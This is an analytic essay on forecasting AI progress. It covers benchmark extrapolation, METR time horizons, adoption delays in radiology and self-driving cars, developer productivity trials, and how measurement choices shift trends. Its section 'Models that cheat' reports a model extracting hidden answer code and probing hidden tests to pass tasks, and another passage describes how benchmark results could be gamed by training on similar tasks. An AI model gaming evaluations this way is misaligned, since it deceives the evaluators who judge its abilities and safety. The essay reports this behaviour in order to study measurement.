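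Their forecasts for January 2026, published in February 2025, were a harder test. They used Elo ratings and release dates, and the results can be compared with those of AI Digest's survey.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest's respondents | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

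The formula and AI Digest's respondents made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks. On RE-Bench the formula was much too low, partly because its data came from METR's fairly simple agents, while the outcome is a record score. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they left out the gains from reasoning models, whereas most of AI Digest's respondents had just seen o3's results. The formula's central date for reaching an expert's score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year late. Its 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was likely to include the actual date but too wide to help much with planning.

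A single ability score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index and 164 on a software version. At 15 points a year, that six-point gap is about five months of progress.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Forecasters can fit the second curve only after scores have started to rise. If every model so far has scored zero, a curve that starts rising next month fits the data as well as one that starts rising in ten years.

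Erdil (2025) builds a broader argument on this weakness in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does at least minimally. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should reason from how hard the task is, using the human brain as a guide. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate what is coming.

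The FrontierMath series supports his first claim, at least in hindsight. Scores rose from 5% in July 2025 to 38% in March 2026, a gain of 0.31 logits a month. Six more months at that rate would give 79% on the original problems. The June correction added another 1.2 to 1.7 logits for the systems with scores on both sets, which brings the forecast to between 93% and 95%. Astra scored 97.6%, one or two problems above that forecast. Nobody could have made the whole calculation in March, because the correction had not yet happened.

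Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the second claim. In March the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so forecasters had no trend to extend. But Erdil's method would not have predicted when scores would rise either, because it is too coarse to distinguish between puzzle tests.

Erdil's historical examples are less convincing. One is Frey and Osborne's 2013 prediction that computers would do best on problems where success is measurable and easy to check. They assumed programmers would have to write out rules for every situation, which deep learning proved wrong. But their prediction has held up rather well, since AI in 2026 is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Erdil concedes that clear goals matter because they make training easier.

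Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which left out programming, mathematics and image generation. A fair count would include the abilities that people expected but did not get, as well as those that arrived, which are easy to list in hindsight. Simon, Newell and Minsky also forecast abilities that no machine of their day had, and they were decades too early.

Instead of extrapolating, Erdil estimates the chance that AI developers will find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's by 2030. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in a person's first thirty years. Developers can already match both figures, as well as the amount of data a person learns from on most tasks, but they don't yet have the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil spreads the probability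 evenly over the fifteen powers of ten from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵. He expects total computing to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% because of doubts about the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is based on physics and is the most that evolution could have used. Lowering that limit to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20% to 30%, and lowering it to 10³⁵ raises it to 60%. Moravec's forecasts had a similar weakness, since computers that matched his estimate of the brain's speed did not gain the brain's abilities.

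The next hard test, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Each AI gets $300 of computing per problem to produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the problems (3%). At FrontierMath's old rate of 0.3 logits a month, AI would solve half of the set about a year later. But two solutions are very little data for fitting a curve, and we can't use the human brain as a guide because no human had solved these problems either.

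## Why can AI pass tests on schedule and still come into use later than forecast?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, according to the longer quotation in Inside Story. That ten-year period is now ending.

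Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the forecast in that remark from the advice. Hinton was forecasting that software would take over the reading of scans, which was within his expertise. His advice about training radiologists depended on what else they do and how many scans doctors order. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Hinton said in 2025 he had been speaking only about image analysis.

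The forecast about software has partly come true. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. But the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, says that most of the programs look for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a lung CT scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs and know what to ask each one. Software can therefore beat doctors on one test after another and still be unable to describe everything wrong in a scan.

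The advice was bad. Someone who started radiology training in 2016 finished five or six years later and entered a profession with a severe shortage. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed said the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10% in ten years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open jobs.

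Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans, and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If software had taken over all the reading, each radiologist could have handled one and a half times as many cases. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would still have needed about five-sixths as many radiologists as before. Doctors still do the reading, however. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and a company that retrains an approved program needs a new approval.

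### Self-driving cars

In the 2010s, carmakers and technologists promised cars that could drive themselves almost anywhere by about 2020. In December 2026, driverless cars carry many passengers, but only in limited areas.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the leader in driverless rides. It offers them in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.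 The service started late, but its weekly paid rides have doubled every six or seven months on average over that period.

Some roads are still too difficult for self-driving cars. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Three of the company's cars had entered a restricted construction zone, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. It had also suspended them in May, partly because of construction sites, and had recalled 3,800 vehicles before resuming in July.

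Tesla is much further behind, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly promised self-driving cars sooner than the company could deliver them. Its robotaxis serve parts of six metropolitan areas, mainly on slow roads, and had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that private owners may be able to let their cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's service zones.

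Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, attributes the delay to problems that developers can discover only in sequence. A car has to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to encounter debris, and it has to handle debris before it encounters many fire crews. Developers who have solved the known problems can't tell how many unknown ones remain. Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits this account. But the essay also said that self-driving cars were not ready for wide use, and within three years Waymo was providing half a million rides a week. The remaining problems kept its cars from driving everywhere, but Waymo could still run a large service on roads it had chosen.

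### How much reliability a job needs

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in every 53,000 five-mile trips. A car that completed 99.9% of such trips without hurting anyone would do extremely well on most tests, but it would have 53 times as many injury crashes as human drivers.

Computer work usually requires less reliability, but a model with good test results is still far from being a dependable worker. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both numbers into METR's formula gives a slope *β* of 0.58, which we can use to calculate the model's horizon at any other success rate. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months and that the slope stays the same.

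| Success rate | Length of task | Wait until tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes reach this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | none |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 months |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 45 months |

Someone who expects AI to take over a kind of work as soon as its 50% horizon reaches the length of the tasks involved will be more than a year too early if the work needs 80% reliability, and nearly four years too early if it needs 99%. The figures for 90% and 99% are rough because they extend METR's curve well beyond its two published points. If the 50% horizon were five times the 80% horizon, as was typical of earlier models, the wait for 99% would be 31 months.

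The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also affects how accurate the 2026 forecasts look. If it is still as large as it was for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon of 40 hours reported in November corresponds to an 80% horizon of less than four hours, close to the 3.4 hours that LEAP's experts predicted for the end of the year. The older, smaller ratio gives seven to ten hours.

Errors also accumulate over a long job. Suppose an AI handles insurance claims in 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the claims correctly. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. On a test of single steps, the rise from 95% to 99% would look like a small gain near the maximum score, but it more than doubles the number of correct claims. If the AI notices and fixes nine out of ten of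 its mistakes, 95% per step becomes 99.5%, and it completes about 90% of the claims correctly.

Unreliable AI can still save time when people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person a time *T*, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing it and checking the result takes a time *c*. If the person redoes every failed task, the average time per task is

c + (1 − p)·T

Suppose a person does a task themselves whenever the AI fails at it. The AI then saves time on average only if its chance of success is greater than the time spent instructing and checking it divided by the time the task takes a person. On a two-hour task with a 50% chance of success, 12 minutes of instructing and checking brings the average down to 72 minutes, but 72 minutes of instructing and checking raises it to 132. A radiologist who has to read every scan anyway saves little time, however good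 the software is, and a taxi with a safety driver saves no labour.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected developers' productivity on real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

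The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their own projects so well that AI had less to add. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Preliminary tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of those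 solutions as successes.

METR's own trend makes the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so if its success rate fell with task length at the typical rate, it would complete only about a third of two-hour tasks by itself. AI 2027 lowered its speed-up estimate because of the trial, but results from a model this limited are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

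In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

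METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Some ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier.

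The trial thus lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they value it, though the first trial showed that they can misjudge how much time it saves. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20%, far below the doubling or tripling that some enthusiasts describe, even though it deliberately uses values that lean high.

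### More code, few more releases

Even when AI saves programmers time, users may not get much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

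| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits thus came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that more of one can't make up for any lack of the other, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily it can.

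A simple version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human review, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%, because people could not review more code than they do now. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several stages. The limit would disappear if AI took over the reviewing. The estimate describes the tools of 2022 to 2026, so we can't use it to predict how long the bottleneck will last.

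Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study could miss real gains because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use and counts releases without measuring how much each release improved the software. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial, although tests on tools without AI supported the method.

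### Why revenue grew anyway

Limited reliability and human bottlenecks don't seem to always delay the use of AI, since AI companies have earned more than forecasters expected. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached about $30 billion at the end of 2025, almost twice the median forecast in AI Digest's survey.

Revenue from AI can grow quickly long before AI is reliable enough to do a whole job alone. Part of the reason may be that customers pay for the work AI does, even if they never use the result. A company that buys an AI coding tool pays for the code the tool writes whether or not a release follows, and the number of lines rose far more than the number of releases. Customers can also start with tasks that are easy to check, where a model that often fails still saves time.

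The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI has not spread further outside programming because it lacks necessary abilities. He rejects the common explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology, pointing out that they hire people all the time. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it could read all of a firm's records in minutes and the firm could copy it once it had proved useful.

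Patel thinks current models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between laboratories, and that nobody will build a training programme for each. A person learns them from a few corrections. Radiology programs that each detect a single finding are a good example of the problem he describes.

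Patel's argument is weaker where the law requires a person. A physician must make the final reading of a scan, and Tesla must keep a safety driver in every robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. Better software would not change these rules, so adoption can lag behind ability for years. Missing abilities explain more of the delay in ordinary office work, where few such rules apply.

His account is also consistent with fast revenue growth. He notes that office workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and puts AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that. With revenue of $30 billion, the fraction is closer to a thousandth, so AI companies could earn that much by replacing or assisting a tiny share of office work. Revenue forecasters were predicting growth from a small base, while people who predicted the end of whole professions would be right only if AI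 could do nearly everything in a job.

Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all office work. That revenue may come early, since a second year of growth at the 2025 rate would have taken the three companies to more than $140 billion by the end of 2026. He thinks models may need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do. One reader replied that AI that automates most coding could shorten the remaining research to one to three years. That would happen only if faster coding led to faster research, and in Demirer and colleagues' data most of the extra code did not even lead to extra releases.

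## How much of the measured trend depends on how it is measured?

Forecasts that extend METR's chart of time horizons carry over any errors in it. Suppose METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all double the true values. Every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be right, because halving every value lowers a straight line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Forecasts of when AI will manage a 40-hour task would be too early by one doubling time, about four months. An error that grows as models improve matters more because it changes the slope, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend.

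### The shape of the fitted curve

The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was in how it fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The software should have found the curve that best matched the results, but it also penalised steep curves, so all of them came out slightly too shallow. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so those tasks largely determine the curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The mistake therefore inflated the horizons of recent models and made progress look faster. Correcting it lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

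The curve is still sensitive to results that ought to matter little. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When a METR researcher changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, according to METR's March note on modelling assumptions. It fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. The horizon at 80% success nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves also tended to lower recent 50% horizons and raise the 80% ones. A curve with the same slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions for unseen groups of tasks.

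Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, started from that version and dropped another assumption. In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length reduces the logarithm of a model's odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how much harder longer tasks are:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *α* is an AI system's ability, *β* is a slope that all systems share, and *f* is a flexible curve that converts the time *t* a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. They fitted this model to the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve *f* was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI even though the longest took people fifteen times as long as the shortest.

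To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. The new curve was better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two versions nearly matched for the strongest systems.

If ability rises steadily, the time horizon should rise quickly through the flat stretch. This is why going from 3 minutes to 30 was easier for AI than the next tenfold rise, and why it makes progress look faster than it was. METR's published horizons partly avoid this problem by accident. After rescaling, they match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost exactly, and more closely than they match the two statisticians' own horizon estimates. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than it tracks time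 horizons in minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise, and they did not use release dates in their fit. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those METR has tested. Even if ability grew as steadily as before, horizons would increase rapidly if longer tasks were again only slightly harder, and would barely increase if they were much harder.

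### Too few long tasks

METR has no reliable measurement of how long people take on 29% of the 228 tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. According to METR, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours.

The times are also imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are likely to be overestimates. If a task takes four hours but an expert estimated twelve, a model that solves it gets credit for a twelve-hour task. METR tentatively calculates that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Older models rarely solved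 such long tasks, so the error inflates their horizons less, which also makes progress look faster than it is.

Other errors in the human times affect old and new models more evenly. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the answer wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, a typical professional would take longer on the long tasks than the recorded times, and recent progress has been faster than the chart suggests.

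Having few tasks also makes a score easier to inflate. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. One more success on those tasks raises the success rate by seven percentage points. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company could train its model on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to, which would make progress look faster.

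METR checked whether training on its published tasks had inflated the results by leaving those tasks out, about 15% of the set. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of problem and that, with so few long tasks, a handful of successes can change the result a lot.

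The next table applies these choices to Opus 4.6. The last column gives the average doubling time over the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, assuming GPT-4's horizon stays at 3.5 minutes.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the March correction | 14.5 hours | 4.4 months |
| After the correction | 12 hours | 4.6 months |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | 4.8 months |
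| Adjusted for imprecise human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for imprecise human times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.4 months |

The horizon in the first row is nearly three times that in the last, but the doubling times differ by only a month because the difference is spread over almost three years of growth. The same measurement choices matter far more over a short period. Compared with the January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a horizon of 12 hours means 1.2 doublings in three months, and one of 7 hours 11 minutes means 0.4.

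None of these rows includes the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Once a model can solve most of the longest tasks, METR can hardly distinguish it from a stronger one, which makes progress look slower than it is. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

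METR added longer tasks in November, which raised the ceiling on the task lengths it can measure, though Kinniment and colleagues announced the results under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tasks could account for part of the rise to the latest reading of 40 hours.

### Models that cheat

Newer models sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

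| How METR counted attempts that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The scoring rule alone makes the highest figure at least 24 times the lowest. At four months per doubling, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

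The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. If models cheat more as they improve, the rule makes progress look slower. Counting cheating as success makes progress look faster, as does any cheating that METR fails to detect. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions, so another laboratory could get different results from the same model.

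METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is dangerous. But if evaluators use the trend to decide which number is plausible, that number is no longer independent evidence that the trend has continued.

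### Long projects that split into short ones

The time horizon may stop being meaningful for very long tasks, even if METR can measure it accurately. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants tasks in which each step depends on the ones before, such as debugging a complicated system.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra argues that the longer a task is, the more likely it can be divided among several people. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging. A simple browser game that takes one person a day has separate parts, but they affect each other so much that one person will probably finish it fastest. A month-long project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years. Most large software projects may therefore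 be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing the pieces. Its horizon, measured in solo human time, would suddenly become enormous. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the curve that converts human time into difficulty would become flat again for tasks longer than a few weeks. Progress on the chart would then look much faster than the actual gain in ability.

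Much depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Suppose a project has twelve 80-hour pieces that must all succeed. An AI with a 50% horizon of 80 hours, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, would finish the whole project about once in 4,000 attempts. To finish it half the time, the AI would need a 94% success rate on each piece, unless it could spot its failures and try again.

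Cotra doubts that splitting projects will work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work into pieces that don't require this might take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would. One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this hardly differs from the time one person needs, but for longer tasks the gap could grow quickly.

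### Faulty problems and convenient ones

Benchmarks that measure progress in percentages contain errors that lower scores, such as wrong answers in the key or tests that reject correct solutions. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's problems are faulty in this way, and a system improves from solving 50% of the sound problems to solving 95%. Its score will rise only from 40% to 76%. In logits, which rise steadily as ability does, the gain will look about half as large as it is.

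Such errors made progress on Tier 4 of FrontierMath look too slow until Epoch AI's correction raised one unchanged system's score from 48% to about 76%. They could also partly explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecasts in 2025. If the tests for a tenth of its problems rejected correct solutions, the record score's rise from 71.7% to 80.9% was a rise from 80% to 90% on the sound problems, or 0.8 logits instead of 0.5.

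Other faults, such as tests that accept wrong solutions or problems that models have seen in training, push scores up and make progress look faster.

The choice of what to test may matter more than errors in the tests. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can check, because they are cheap to score. AI companies prefer them too for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. The charts therefore mostly measure progress on the work that companies can most easily train models to do. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends on judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but cautioned that the index behind this estimate measures easily checked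 tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is far less capable in real work than METR's chart implies and that the gap is widening. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks by themselves. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

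We can use METR's formula to turn each month's two percentages into a rough time horizon if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The October figure is one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for METR's tasks. Some of this gap is expected because METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. The mix of tasks also matters, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

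It is much less clear whether the gap is widening. The 50% horizon in this calculation doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's. Naam finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart from June to October. The calculation supports his finding if each month has its own slope, because the 80% horizon then rises only from 13 minutes to 16. But if both months share an average slope, the kind of curve that predicted best in METR's tests, the 80% horizon quadruples in seven months, from 7 minutes to 28. OpenAI's four percentages are compatible with either result, because they are all below 50%, so the 80% horizon lies well outside their range.

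## How can a change of pace be told from noise?

OpenAI's records of its own agents cover seven months, and METR's chart covers about seven years. Even so, the doubling time on METR's chart depends on where the calculation starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a rate for each of three starting years. The last column below applies each rate to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

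| Models since | Doubling time | 50% horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 130 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 410 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 2,200 hours |

The lowest forecast is a little over three working weeks, and the highest is more than a working year.

The middle rate has done best so far. If the 40 hours reported in November belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the three rates would have given 25, 37 and 62 hours for it. This is a weak test, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. From the lower end, the horizon would have doubled every 72 days to reach 40 hours in seven months, while from the upper end it would have shrunk.

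The measured rate also depends on the tasks used. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days when measured from 2023 and 109 days when measured from 2024. On the enlarged set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the sampling of tasks, but not from the choice of starting year.

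### Choosing the start date after seeing the curve

Short periods give unreliable rates. Suppose *n* models come out at regular intervals over a period *L*, and their scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation *σ*. The standard error of the line's slope is then roughly

(σ / L) · √(12 / n)

Halving the period also halves the number of models, so the error in the estimated rate grows by a factor of 2.8. The shortest periods therefore tend to produce both the fastest and the slowest rates, even if the underlying pace never changes. The record scores listed in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* are an example.

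| From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 6 |

A straight line fitted to the 13 records that reasoning models set from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year, and no record is much more than two points away from it. Ordinary scatter is enough to explain the slump of mid-2025 and the surge of the following winter.

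Someone who looks at the chart before choosing which period to test can easily find a stretch that seems to show a change. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests on overlapping periods are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

Optimists make this mistake when they start the trend line at the beginning of the steepest stretch, and sceptics can make it just as easily by extending a flat one. By today's ECI figures, the highest score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, so anyone who extended that year's trend would have predicted a standstill just before progress sped up. Starting the line in 2019 can also mislead. If the pace really increased in 2024, a line from 2019 averages the old pace with the new one, and its forecasts fall further behind actual progress every year.

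A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing the start date for a reason unrelated to the curve, or by testing the fitted line on models released later.

### Epoch AI's test on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) takes the second approach. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2. Steady progress is a straight line on all four scales. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with *y* as the score and *t* as the time in years.

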